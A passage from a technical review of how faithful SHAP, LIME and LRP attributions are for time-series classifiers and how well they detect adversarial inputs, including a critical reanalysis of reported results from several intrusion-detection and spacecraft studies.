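The attributions pass if altering the top-ranked steps costs more accuracy than altering random ones.

The linear alarm model from the worked example illustrates this kind of test. Its four readings contribute 1.0, −0.4, 0.1 and −0.1 to a score of 0.6, and the alarm sounds when the score is above 0. Setting the top-ranked reading to zero lowers the score to −0.4 and silences the alarm, while setting any other single reading to zero leaves it sounding. A reading chosen at random would silence the alarm only one time in four, so the ranking passes the test.

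Schlegel and colleagues altered the series in four ways. They set a reading to zero or to its inverse (the highest value in the series minus the reading). To test whether the model used the shape of the series, they also took a short stretch starting at a high-scoring step and either reversed it or replaced its readings with their average.

Later studies alter the steps gradually and track the model's confidence. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, go through each series twice, once starting from the most relevant steps and once from the least relevant. They then compute a degradation score,

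DS = (1/m) Σ ( pᵢ(least relevant first) − pᵢ(most relevant first) )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the original class at stage i of m. A score near 1 means that the top-ranked steps mattered and the bottom-ranked ones didn't. At 0 the order made no difference, and a negative score means that the low-ranked steps mattered more.

### Unrealistic replacements

Perturbation tests, like SHAP and LIME, can create series unlike anything the model was trained on. In early experiments reported in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) saw a classifier's confidence drop from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, whether or not the altered steps were relevant. In a test that alters only the top-ranked steps, such a drop would make the attributions look faithful even if they were not. Many studies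 alter only these steps, which Šimić and colleagues argue can lead to wrong conclusions.

The replacement value can also favour one class. If a network has learned to associate zeros with the class "normal", zeroing steps in a normal series strengthens the prediction, however good the attributions are. Baer and colleagues found such differences between classes on four UCR datasets, often largest with the replacement values that worked best overall. An average can hide these differences, since degradation scores of 1 for one class and 0 for the other average to 0.5. Baer and colleagues therefore subtract half the difference between the classes from the average, which gives 0 in this example. An intrusion detector processes mostly harmless traffic, so an average over its test data may reveal little about the attributions for malicious windows.

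In *Evaluation of Post-hoc Interpretability Methods in Time-Series Classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) replaced up to 80% of the steps in the training series with random noise, in blocks of one to seven steps, and used the same kind of noise in the test. Because the network had been trained on such series, a loss of confidence should reflect missing information rather than unfamiliar input. Šimić and colleagues object that this requires retraining, which is unrealistic for someone who has to explain a finished model. A defender who retrained would also be testing a different network from the one in use.

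Another option is to build artificial series in which the informative parts are known. However, Šimić and colleagues point out that a network may need only some of those parts, so an explanation method that correctly ignores the rest gets a lower score. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) avoids this problem by defining the correct score of a part as the change in the model's output when that part is removed. It uses artificial data from which a part can be removed without leaving an odd-looking gap.

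This definition still favours some methods over others. Suppose a series contains two pulses and either one is enough for the classification. Removing one pulse doesn't change the classification, so the correct score for each is zero. SHAP would give each pulse half the credit and score worse on the test, although this is correct by its own definition.

Tests against known answers in artificial data do not always agree with perturbation tests. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) compares the two on simple artificial series. Perturbation often gave the attributions better scores for one class, while comparison with the known answers gave them better scores for the other. This is worrying for real data, where perturbation is usually the only test available. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026)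 found 52 evaluation metrics in existing software, 27 of which rely on perturbation. Only two of the 52 are designed specifically for time series, and none for explanations in the frequency domain.

### Results for SHAP, LIME and LRP

Schlegel and colleagues compared five methods on ten datasets, nine from the UCR archive and one heartbeat dataset. They trained a small convolutional network (CNN) and a small LSTM on each dataset, and added larger residual networks (ResNets) where earlier papers had supplied them. The table gives the average loss in accuracy, normalised by the original accuracy, for two of the four alterations.

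| | CNN, inverse | CNN, average | LSTM, inverse | LSTM, average | ResNet, inverse | ResNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| LRP | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Random steps | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

SHAP beat random steps in all 12 combinations of network and alteration, and Schlegel and colleagues concluded that it was robust across models. LRP did better than SHAP on the CNN for three of the four alterations but worse on the LSTM for all four. LIME came last, with a smaller loss than random steps in 8 of the 12 combinations. Schlegel and colleagues attributed this to LIME's linear model and to the large number of inputs, since every time step counted as one.

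The results depend heavily on how the readings are altered. Inverting random steps lowered the CNN's score by 0.45, while inverting the steps LRP marked as relevant lowered it by only 0.39, so LRP fails that test. Yet LRP has the best result of any method when averages replace the readings. SHAP beats random steps in the inverse test by only 0.01. Schlegel and colleagues called the experiments preliminary, and they described SHAP only in terms of Shapley values, without naming the algorithm they used.

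Schlegel, Keim and colleagues (2020) followed up with *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models*, a plan to test whether SHAP's lead would hold with 15 methods, six kinds of network and seven alterations. The paper is a preregistration, published before the experiments, and contains no results. According to Šimić and colleagues, Schlegel's group later tested 16 alterations, found that the choice of alteration significantly affected the outcome, and recommended combining several.

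Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, tested nine methods, including LRP, LIME and Kernel SHAP, on two kinds of convolutional network and six datasets. They found that no method was best overall. When they altered single time steps, LIME's poor result from 2019 did not recur. Its average faithfulness score was similar to those of LRP and Kernel SHAP, though all three scored below GradCAM, which uses activations from inside a convolutional network.

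The three methods differed more on the other four properties that Löffler and colleagues measured for classifiers:

- **Dependence on the model.** If a network's weights are replaced with random values, its attributions should change. Those of LIME and Kernel SHAP did, while LRP often returned similar scores.
- **Robustness to small changes in the input.** LIME scored low. LRP and Kernel SHAP were relatively robust.
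- **Consistency within a class.** LIME and Kernel SHAP gave unstable attributions for series of the same class.
- **Difference between classes.** GradCAM distinguished best between the most and least likely class, and none of the three stood out.

LRP's result on the first property is a serious weakness. If scores barely change when the model's training is undone, they cannot contain much information about what the model learned. Löffler and colleagues caution that the result of this check also depends on the data, so it is not enough on its own.

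Turbé and colleagues tested six methods on nine combinations of three networks and three datasets. Four of the methods approximate Shapley values, and the six do not include LIME or LRP. Their main measure tracks how much confidence the network loses as noise replaces the top-ranked time steps, and takes the area under that curve, so higher is better. Shapley value sampling, which adds the inputs in random orders and averages each one's effect, came first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations. Kernel SHAP did worse than a random ranking in four. For a Transformer (a network built on attention) trained on artificial data, Shapley value sampling scored 0.943, Kernel SHAP 0.362 and the random ranking 0.407.

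Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity, so a gap this wide probably comes from estimation error. Kernel SHAP and LIME both fit a regression over hundreds of separate time steps, which requires many samples. This supports Schlegel and colleagues' explanation for LIME's failure, but it also means that SHAP is dependable only with some algorithms and settings.

Grouping the time steps should help, and recent results suggest it does. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026) applied Kernel SHAP to windows of time instead of single steps. On heart recordings, its measure of faithfulness, a correlation with a maximum of 1, was 0.88 when zeros or averages replaced the original values and 0.91 when the replacements were drawn from the data. The choice of replacement made a bigger difference on recordings of body movement. With zeros, the correlation was 0.86 for one model and 0.46 for another,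 while values drawn from the data gave 0.96 and 0.95.

Replacements from two generative models scored lower on the heart recordings, at 0.85 and 0.63, even though they should look more realistic. The test may be partly responsible. Löffler and colleagues warn that faithfulness measures tend to give higher scores to attribution methods that work the way the measure does.

Other tests from 2025 and 2026 gave conflicting rankings for LIME. In tests on time series by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, LIME and RISE, a method that hides random parts of the input, did better than the other methods, though neither came close to the correct scores. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found the opposite order, with SHAP ahead of LIME, for deep networks that inspect traffic features. SHAP's scores correlated at 0.63 with the effect of replacing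 each feature, and LIME's at 0.28. In a version of the test that accounts for network protocols, SHAP's correlation was 0.62 and LIME's was −0.07, so features that LIME scored higher tended to matter slightly less.

The broadest of these studies, by Šimić and colleagues, tested 12 attribution methods with 23 alterations on five kinds of network and found no method that was best everywhere. The most faithful method depended on both the network and the data. They recommend running a set of different alterations and giving more weight to those that suit the model and data. A defender would have to repeat these tests for each monitored model, since a good result on engine noise does not carry over to water-plant data.

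### Disagreement between methods

Turbé and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single heart recording, using four methods to explain why a Transformer had diagnosed right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. Shapley sampling marked one compact region, which matched a feature that cardiologists look for. Kernel SHAP's scores were scattered, and the other two methods gave different maps again. The match with medical knowledge does not prove that the network used that feature, but the perturbation test also favoured Shapley sampling. For Transformers on heart data, Shapley sampling scored 0.619, while Kernel SHAP scored 0.150, slightly below the 0.156 for a random ranking.

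In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They trained 90 networks, ten for each of nine diagnoses, on about 870,000 heart recordings and applied 12 attribution methods, though not LIME or LRP. Correlations were uniformly low between methods built on different principles. Even among methods that compare the input with a baseline, correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.96.

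Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because a gradient and a SHAP value measure different things. Arends and colleagues therefore used the correlations to measure how similar the methods were, and tested faithfulness separately. Saliency and SmoothGrad, both based on plain gradients, were among the four methods best at finding time steps that mattered to the network, but Shapley sampling was not. However, the Saliency and SmoothGrad explanations also kept some of their original pattern after Arends and colleagues randomised all the network's weights, so two accepted tests of the same methods gave conflicting results. In the tests by Baer and colleagues, plain gradients were often no better than a random order.

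Retraining a model also changes its attributions. For most methods, Arends and colleagues found average correlations of 0.41 to 0.65 between the attributions of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. These networks may have learned to use different features, in which case their attributions should differ. Either way, a defender who has recorded a baseline of normal attributions must record a new one after every model update.

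*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) reports similar figures for models that predict how many more cycles an aircraft engine will last. Rank correlations between explanations from differently initialised models were 0.63 for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a baseline and the input, and 0.56 for occlusion, which removes parts of the input in turn. Every method was stable under light noise, which barely changed the rankings (correlations of about 0.98), but the methods differed in faithfulness. Deleting the top-ranked 20% of the input moved the prediction by about 35 cycles for integrated gradients and occlusion, but only 13 for attention weights. The attention weights came from a Transformer and the other scores from an LSTM, so part of that gap may be due to the models.

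### Faithful attributions and attacked inputs

All these benchmarks use clean series, and a method can do well on them without revealing any attack. In the linear worked example, SHAP's attributions are exactly right, yet FGSM and harmless noise both produce a drift of 0.2. Detection requires the attributions of attacked inputs to differ from those of normal inputs by more than those of normal inputs differ from each other, and a perturbation test measures neither difference.

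Of the properties that Löffler and colleagues measured, consistency within a class is the most relevant to detecting attacks. If LIME or Kernel SHAP gives very different scores to two ordinary walking recordings, the range of normal attributions widens, and the attributions for an attacked recording are more likely to fall within it. The right level of consistency depends on the data, because informative patterns may occur at different moments in different recordings.

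Turbé and colleagues raise a further difficulty for detectors that use explanation drift. They checked whether a step with 10% of the total score also accounts for 10% of the model's output, and found that it generally does not. The scores work better for ranking steps than for measuring how much each one contributes. Drift averages the differences between score values, so some of what it measures may not correspond to anything in the model's behavior. A detector could compare rankings instead, but it would then miss an attack that scales all the scores up or down together.

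An unfaithful method might still detect attacks. If LRP's scores mostly reflect the input, they will change when an attacker adds a visible ripple to the series, regardless of how the model uses it. The detector would then be inspecting the input indirectly, and its scores would be of little use to an analyst who wants to know why the model erred. Faithfulness therefore matters more for explaining attacks than for detecting them. It also does not protect against an attacker who targets the explanation as well, since *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* describes an attack that changes the prediction while keeping the explanation plausible.

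### Speed and the case for LRP

Kalam and Poravi (2026) reviewed about 60 studies published up to June 2025 on explanation methods for time series and their use against stealthy attacks. In their abstract, they criticise SHAP-based approaches as inefficient and potentially unstable under noise. They describe LRP's efficiency as vital for real-time detection, but note that its dependence on the model's architecture makes it hard to adapt. They recommend developing efficient methods that work with any architecture, "possibly extending LRP".

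LRP certainly needs little compute, but SHAP can also be fast enough for real-time use. *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP* (2026) set a real-time limit of 100 milliseconds, and both SHAP and a version smoothed over time stayed within it. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, standard SHAP took 65 milliseconds per explanation for a deep network and LIME took 92. The protocol-aware versions took 829 and 1,691 milliseconds.

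At 65 milliseconds per window, explanations are more than fast enough for a plant that produces one window per second. A network monitor could explain only about 15 windows per second on the same hardware, far too few for a busy connection.

A defender could start with GradientSHAP if they want a fast method that, unlike LRP, needs no special rules for each type of layer. It was among the three best methods in the tests by Baer and colleagues, along with integrated gradients and occlusion. However, its scores vary from run to run, while LRP's do not.

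A model's architecture affects the quality of LRP's explanations as well as how easy the method is to apply. In the 2019 comparison by Schlegel and colleagues, LRP did much better on the CNN than on the LSTM. LRP can also require a lot of tuning. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), a study of networks that analyse gene activity, used a perturbation test to choose the most faithful combination of propagation rules for each architecture. "LRP" in a benchmark can therefore refer to several different sets of rules, and a poor score may reflect the choice of rules.

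Newer software makes LRP easier to apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which assigns rules to basic operations such as additions and multiplications instead of whole layers. It handled 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and audio, with no code specific to any one model. The audio network is the most similar of these to a sensor model. DynamicLRP largely removes the need to adapt LRP by hand, but this coverage only shows that it can produce scores, so a defender would still have to test how faithful those scores are on the model they are defending.

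## Experiments in detecting attacked sequences

The earliest experiments used images. Fidel and colleagues reasoned that an image classifier relies on both robust and non-robust features. Robust features, such as the wheels of a car, change only if someone alters the picture a great deal. Non-robust features are faint patterns that help predict the class, but a small perturbation can reverse them. An attack mostly changes the non-robust features, so an attacked image should give the classifier an odd mixture of evidence. In one example, a photograph of a car that PGD had altered to pass as a cat kept two of the five neurons whose scores stood out for cars and gained part of the pattern typical of cats.

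Fidel and colleagues built their detector in four steps:

1. Attack a trained classifier with a variety of methods and keep the images that fool it.
2. For each normal and attacked image, use Deep SHAP to score how much each neuron in the classifier's penultimate layer contributed to each class.
3. Join the scores into one vector, which they call a signature.
4. Train a small neural network to separate normal signatures from attacked ones.

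For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, each signature has 640 values (64 neurons × 10 classes). The detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It needs only the image being checked, not a clean copy to compare it with.

Fidel and colleagues also trained detectors with one combination of attack and distance measure left out at a time, then tested them on that combination. The ROC-AUC hardly changed, at 0.965 and 0.973. This only partly tests whether the detectors can recognize new attacks, because a detector tested on PGD under one distance measure could have trained on PGD under another.

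The signatures may contain nothing that the neurons' activations do not. If a layer feeds directly into a weighted sum, the SHAP value of neuron i for output c is

φᵢ = wᵢ꜀ · (aᵢ − āᵢ)

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation, āᵢ is its average over the background images and wᵢ꜀ is the weight between neuron and output. The 640 values are then 64 activations, centred and multiplied by fixed numbers. The formula is more complicated if SHAP explains the class probabilities instead of the sums behind them, but the 64 activations still determine every value. Earlier detectors had read the activations directly, and Fidel and colleagues list one with an average accuracy of 0.87. Its developers tested it on different attacks, so the figures do not show whether the SHAP step helped.

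### From images to sequences of explanations

In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022) attacked a simulated drone that uses a depth camera to steer around obstacles. The basic iterative method cut the share of courses the drone completed from 97% to 35%. They tested two detectors. A convolutional network that used the SHAP values of a single depth image was right 80% of the time, while an LSTM that used the SHAP values of a hidden layer over ten time steps was right 91% of the time.

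The LSTM was also faster, since a hidden layer has fewer values to explain than an image. But the two detectors differ in the layer they explain, the type of network and the use of time, so we can't tell from the two figures how much of the gain came from tracking how the explanations change. Hickling and colleagues also point out that detection rates in the image study ranged from 12.6% to 100% depending on the attack and dataset, though most were above 90%.

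Aouf's group then moved from drones to spacecraft. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023) trained a network to estimate a satellite's position and orientation from a picture taken by an approaching craft. The network's final layer of 1,000 neurons feeds nine outputs, three for position and six for orientation. Deep SHAP gives each neuron a score for each output, and an LSTM reads the nine rows of 1,000 scores one row at a time.

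The LSTM's sequence is a list of outputs, and all nine rows come from the same frame. The detector has no memory of the previous frame. If the last layer is a plain weighted sum, each row is the same 1,000 centred activations multiplied by different fixed weights. The study is often relevant to work on sequences because it uses an LSTM, but it tests the detection of single attacked images.

On three simulated approaches, the detector classified at least 99.96% of frames correctly when FGSM used an ε of 0.05 or more, and 96.9% to 99.0% when ε was 0.01. Wang and colleagues then filmed a scale model of the satellite in a laboratory, where accuracy was 100% for ε of 0.1 and above, 98.44% for 0.05 and 90.44% for 0.01. The perfect scores at 0.3 and 0.5 are weak evidence of the detector's ability, because a change of half the brightness range in every pixel is plainly visible. The paper reports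 average accuracies of 99.21% for the simulation and 96.29% for the laboratory, but the results in its tables average 99.52% and 97.78%.

The weakest attacks were the hardest to detect, but they also did the least harm. In a simulated docking approach, 20 attacked frames in a row at ε = 0.05 made the spacecraft miss its target from five of six starting distances, but it never missed at ε = 0.01.

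Accuracy is a poor measure here because so many frames were attacked. In the laboratory test, an FGSM attack began with a probability of 0.2 and continued for the next ten frames. If the 0.2 applies to each frame, only about four clean frames separate one attack from the next, and more than two thirds of all frames are attacked. The errors at ε = 0.01 could then be missed attacks on about 13% of the attacked frames or false alarms on about a third of the clean ones. An operator could tolerate the missed attacks more easily than the false alarms. FGSM was also the only attack used in both training and testing.

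### Attacks on a traffic classifier

Network traffic provides a more direct test on time series. In *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) attacked two classifiers of traffic from TON_IoT, a public dataset of normal activity and nine kinds of intrusion, such as password cracking and ransomware. They sorted the records, each summarising one connection, by time and by the addresses involved, then split them into windows of five. Each classifier predicts the class of the last record in a window.

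One classifier is an LSTM and the other is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a similar network with fewer gates. They are otherwise identical, with 64 recurrent units followed by a layer of 32 ordinary units. Both were about 96.1% accurate on clean data, but the LSTM found only 12% of the man-in-the-middle attacks and the GRU only 14%. In these attacks, an intruder secretly relays traffic between two parties.

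The clean accuracy may also be too high because Maseno and colleagues assigned overlapping windows to the training and test sets at random. The windows advance by one record at a time, so neighbouring windows share four of their five records. A test window with two neighbours has a 96% chance of having at least one in the training set. Splitting the traffic by date before cutting it into windows would have avoided this overlap between the sets.

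The main attack was FGSM with full access to the model and an ε of 0.1, or a tenth of a standard deviation for numerical features. It lowered the LSTM's accuracy to 60.9% and the GRU's to 51.3%. Maseno and colleagues also report evasion rates of 37.4% and 47.0%. These rates include every window whose predicted class changed, even normal traffic that the attack turned into a false alarm. An intruder would benefit only from changes from malicious to normal.

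The attack would be hard to carry out on a real network. Maseno and colleagues convert categories such as the protocol to whole numbers and mention no rule that stops FGSM from adding 0.1 to those numbers. Each record also appears in up to five windows, and attacking the windows separately can give the same record five different false values. The results show how sensitive the classifiers are, but an intruder who can only send real traffic would have fewer options.

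PGD did more damage than FGSM. The paper's text and its table of results disagree on how much, as these accuracies on a subset of the test data show:

| Attack | LSTM, table | LSTM, text | GRU, table | GRU, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
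| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| PGD, ε = 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

At an ε of 0.03 or 0.05, the LSTM withstands attacks better than the GRU according to the text, but worse according to the table. Only the FGSM result at 0.10 clearly favours the LSTM in both. Scores for individual classes also conflict. For denial-of-service traffic under FGSM, the LSTM's F1-score (a combination of precision and recall with a maximum of 1) is 0.91 in the table but near zero in the text. Until Maseno and colleagues correct these figures, there is little reason to choose one network over the other for its robustness.

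### Drift and overlap

Maseno and colleagues measured how the attack changed the SHAP values in two ways. The first is explanation drift. The second is the top-k overlap between the clean window x and the attacked window x′,

Oₖ(x) = |Sₖ(x) ∩ Sₖ(x′)| / k

where Sₖ is the set of the k inputs with the largest attributions, ignoring their sign. An overlap of 1 means that the attack left the same inputs at the top, though perhaps in a different order, and 0 means that it replaced all of them.

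In the linear alarm model from earlier, FGSM and harmless noise both produced a drift of 0.2. The top-2 overlap was 1 in both cases because the first two readings kept the largest attributions. Drift and overlap, even combined, therefore cannot distinguish the attack, which silenced the alarm, from the noise.

Drift is also tied to the model's output. Because SHAP values add up to the output minus a base value, the differences between the two windows' attributions must add up to the change in the output f if the background data are the same, so that

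drift ≥ |f(x) − f(x′)| / n

for n inputs. In the linear example, FGSM lowered the score by 0.8, and 0.8 divided by four inputs is 0.2, exactly the drift. An attack that moves the output a long way cannot avoid some drift. But this also means that drift may be detecting a change that is visible in the output itself. The study does not compare drift with the simplest alternative, the change in the predicted probability.

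Maseno and colleagues built two detectors from the two measures. The first is a rule that flags a window if the drift is above one threshold or the overlap is below another. The second is a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, that uses six measures: the average drift, its spread, the largest single change, the overall size of the change, the overlap and the share of inputs that changed a lot.

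They tested both detectors with Kernel SHAP on 100 pairs of clean and attacked windows. They tested the rule again on 2,000 samples with the faster GradientExplainer, which estimates SHAP values from gradients.

| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC, 100 pairs, rule | 0.815 | 0.752 |
| ROC-AUC, 100 pairs, logistic regression | 0.884 | 0.871 |
| ROC-AUC, 2,000 samples, rule | 0.705 | 0.732 |
| Recall, 2,000 samples, rule | 0.721 | 0.714 |
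| Specificity, 2,000 samples, rule | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Precision, 2,000 samples, rule | 0.732 | 0.821 |

Maseno and colleagues treat the larger test as the more credible one, but its score of about 0.72 is not directly comparable with the small-sample score of about 0.88. The best small-sample figures come from the logistic regression, which they did not run on the larger set. For the rule alone, the ROC-AUC fell by 0.11 for the LSTM and by only 0.02 for the GRU. The SHAP algorithm also changed between the two tests, so sample size may not be the reason for either drop.

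The logistic regression's advantage over the rule is uncertain. The paper does not state how many of the 100 pairs were in the test set, but the results are consistent with a test set of 30. With 12 positives and 18 negatives, there are 216 positive-negative pairs, and ranking 191 of them correctly gives 0.8843, the value reported for the LSTM. With 14 and 16, there are 224, and ranking 195 correctly gives 0.8705, the value reported for the GRU. If the test set was that small, the margin of error is about ±0.14, which is larger than the gain over the rule.

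Kernel SHAP also adds sampling noise. Maseno and colleagues gave it 100 sampled combinations per explanation and treated every feature of all five records as a separate input. With more than 20 features per record, there would be over 100 inputs, so the regression behind Kernel SHAP would have more unknowns than observations. Two runs on the same window could then differ considerably, which would raise the drift and lower the overlap without any attack. Most of the overlaps in the study were between 0 and 0.4. Explaining each clean window twice would have shown how much of the drift and low overlap came from sampling.

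### The clean twin and the negative cases

Measuring overlap or drift requires the clean version of the attacked window, which a deployed system does not have. If it did, it could use that version and would not need a detector.

The labels raise a second problem. For the 100 pairs, Maseno and colleagues counted a case as positive if the attack changed the predicted class and as negative if it did not. The negatives are therefore all failed attacks, with no ordinary traffic among them. Flagging a failed attack counts as a false alarm, although a network operator would probably want to know about it. SHAP is also unnecessary for detecting a changed prediction when both versions of the window are available, because the two predictions can be compared directly.

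The paper does not describe the labels for the 2,000 samples, but its figures point to the same scheme. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity, where the weight is the share of positives, so

share of positives = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − recall)

This gives 36.9% for the LSTM, with an accuracy of 0.7995, and 47.3% for the GRU, with an accuracy of 0.7915. The evasion rates were 37.4% and 47.0%, respectively. A test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked windows would have given 50% for both.

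The distribution of drift supports this reading. Some of the windows that Maseno and colleagues call normal had more drift than the attacked ones. If a normal case were a clean window paired with itself, its drift would be zero apart from sampling noise. The large values would make sense if FGSM had also altered the "normal" windows.

The study compared how the attributions move when an attack succeeds and when it fails, and found a moderate difference. This gives some support to the hypothesis that when a model's decision changes, the reasons for it change too, but we cannot infer from it how often the detector would raise an alarm on clean traffic.

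Even if the specificity did carry over to clean traffic, precision would be low when attacks are rare. If 1% of 10,000 windows were attacked, the LSTM's detector would catch 72 of the 100 attacked windows and raise about 1,530 false alarms, a precision of 4.5%. The GRU's would reach 4.9%. The precision of 0.73 and 0.82 in the study depends on a test set where more than a third of the cases were positive. Maseno and colleagues recommend drift only as an auxiliary signal to help analysts prioritise suspicious inputs, but at a 1% attack rate even the prioritised list would consist mostly of false alarms.

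The ROC-AUC for the larger test also seems inconsistent with the other figures. A yes-or-no rule has a ROC-AUC equal to the average of its recall and specificity, which is 0.78 for the LSTM and 0.79 for the GRU, but the reported values are 0.70 and 0.73. Perhaps the reported values measure how well drift alone ranks the sequences, while the rule also uses the overlap.

A deployed version could compare each window with a profile of clean attributions for the predicted class, but this would reintroduce the natural variation that the clean twin removes. Suppose an attack shifts an attribution by 0.1, and that attribution varies between ordinary windows with a standard deviation of 0.5. The shift is clear when the window is compared with its twin, but it is only a fifth of the profile's standard deviation, so a detector using the profile would have to combine many such shifts to detect the attack.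 Using the previous window as the reference would reduce the variation, since the two windows share four records, but an attack that lasts more than a moment will have altered that window too.

The signatures of Fidel and colleagues avoid the problem because a trained classifier is given the attributions of one input and learns what is normal. The same design could be used for traffic windows. A fair test would train three detectors on the same windows, one on SHAP values, one on the network's activations and one on the raw records, and compare their false alarm rates on clean traffic from a later date. If the SHAP detector is no better than the others, the explanations are useful for explaining the network's output but do not improve detection.

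All of this evidence concerns SHAP. Searches of arXiv found no detector of attacked sequences that uses LRP or LIME, though one may exist elsewhere. LRP's speed and repeatability are reasons to try it, but its use for detection appears untested. A related study, *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019), examined which packets and features influenced an LSTM that detects network intrusions, but it defended the LSTM by training it on attacked examples, not by detecting them. Attacks in that study succeeded even when they could only change features that seemed unimportant, so a monitor that watches the top-ranked inputs may miss such attacks.

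### SHAP as a tool for choosing features

An explanation method can also help a detector that doesn't take explanations as input. In *An interpretable approach for trustworthy intrusion detection systems against evasion samples*, Nguyen, Do Hoang and colleagues (2023) used SHAP to find the features that matter most to an intrusion classifier. A convolutional network then used those features to decide whether a record that the classifier had labelled harmless was a disguised attack. They used SHAP again to explain the network's decisions to an analyst. The data are single connection records from NSL-KDD, an older intrusion dataset, not sequences, but the results are relevant to every detector in this section.

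The detector had an accuracy of 99.46% on data held out from its training collection. On records from NSL-KDD's separate test file, it caught 32 of 1,348 disguised attacks, a recall of 2.37%, and raised 140 false alarms on 2,895 normal records. Its accuracy there was 65.7%, lower than the 68.2% a detector would have scored by never raising an alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the classifier's weak performance to the test file and to the small samples they used to choose features and build the training dataset. Another likely cause is that they oversampled the rare attack samples before splitting the dataset into training and test sets. They used SMOTE, which creates new samples by interpolating between existing ones, so the first test included samples very similar to those in the training set. High accuracy on a random split is the main evidence for several detectors of adversarial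 attacks, and this study is one of the few that also report results on other data.

The SHAP explanations listed the features that the detector relied on for each set of data. The two lists overlapped, and login status was near the top of both. An analyst who saw only these explanations would have had no reason to suspect that the detector was missing almost 98% of the attacks.

### Detectors that read the series directly

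Other detectors look for traces of the perturbation in the series and ignore how the model used it. In a detector that Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers* (2023), developed, the first step is to convert the series to a recurrence plot, a square grid whose entry in row t and column u is

R(t, u) = |x(t) − x(u)|

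A constant series gives a grid of zeros. If FGSM raises some of its readings by 0.1 and lowers the others by 0.1, every entry that compares a raised reading with a lowered one becomes 0.2. The perturbation is barely visible in a line plot but appears as a chequered pattern in the grid.

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar treat the grid as an image and apply two standard filters, one that suppresses small details and one that amplifies them. Either filter should leave a clean series much the same but change an attacked one. They summarise the contrast in each of the three images (the original and the two filtered versions) with two numbers. A one-class support vector machine learns the normal range of these six numbers from clean series, and a new series counts as attacked if its numbers lie outside that range. The detector therefore needs no attacked examples for training, no access to the model and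 no clean version of the series being tested.

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar tested their one-class detector on all 85 datasets of the UCR archive, against FGSM, BIM, PGD and a variant of BIM with momentum. It ranked above random guessing and above an earlier detector from Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2020), which applies the same one-class approach to measures of how complex and chaotic each series is. They report that the earlier detector reached accuracies of up to 97% but produced unusable values on 13 of the 85 datasets. They also report that the detectors of Teraoka and Tamura (2021), which were trained on both attacked and normal examples, were more accurate in most cases.

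The newer detector was also 3.65 times as fast as the statistical one on average. But the grid grows with the square of the series' length, and the newer detector was slower on the longest series, which had 2,709 steps.

The tests cover far more datasets than the SHAP experiments do, but they omit the figures a defender needs most. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar report their results as ranks, so readers cannot tell how many attacks went undetected. They also set the support vector machine to treat about a tenth of its clean training data as outliers. If it also flags a tenth of new clean series, and 1% of series are attacked, its precision cannot exceed about 9%, even if it catches every attack. That is twice the estimate for the drift detector, but it still means about ten false alarms for each attack detected.

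They did check whether random noise looks like an attack, which is the case where drift and overlap fail in the linear example. On two datasets, they added noise as strong as the adversarial perturbation and plotted the features. The noisy series formed a separate group from both the clean and the attacked ones. This shows that the features can be used to distinguish noise from an attack, but the detector flags whatever differs from clean data, so it would probably flag the noisy series too.

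All these attacks leave the fine texture that gradient signs produce. A smoothed perturbation would leave less of it, and a replayed recording is a genuine series, so it has the texture of one. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar assumed that the attacker is unaware of the detector. Fidel and colleagues also left attacks adapted to their detector to future work.

No published experiment compares a recurrence-plot detector with a SHAP-based one on the same sequences. The two could complement each other, because SHAP measures how inputs affect the model's output, which a recurrence plot of the inputs doesn't show. On present evidence, a defender should start with the recurrence-plot detector, which takes less computation, and add SHAP only if it catches attacks that the first detector misses.

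### Certificates of robustness

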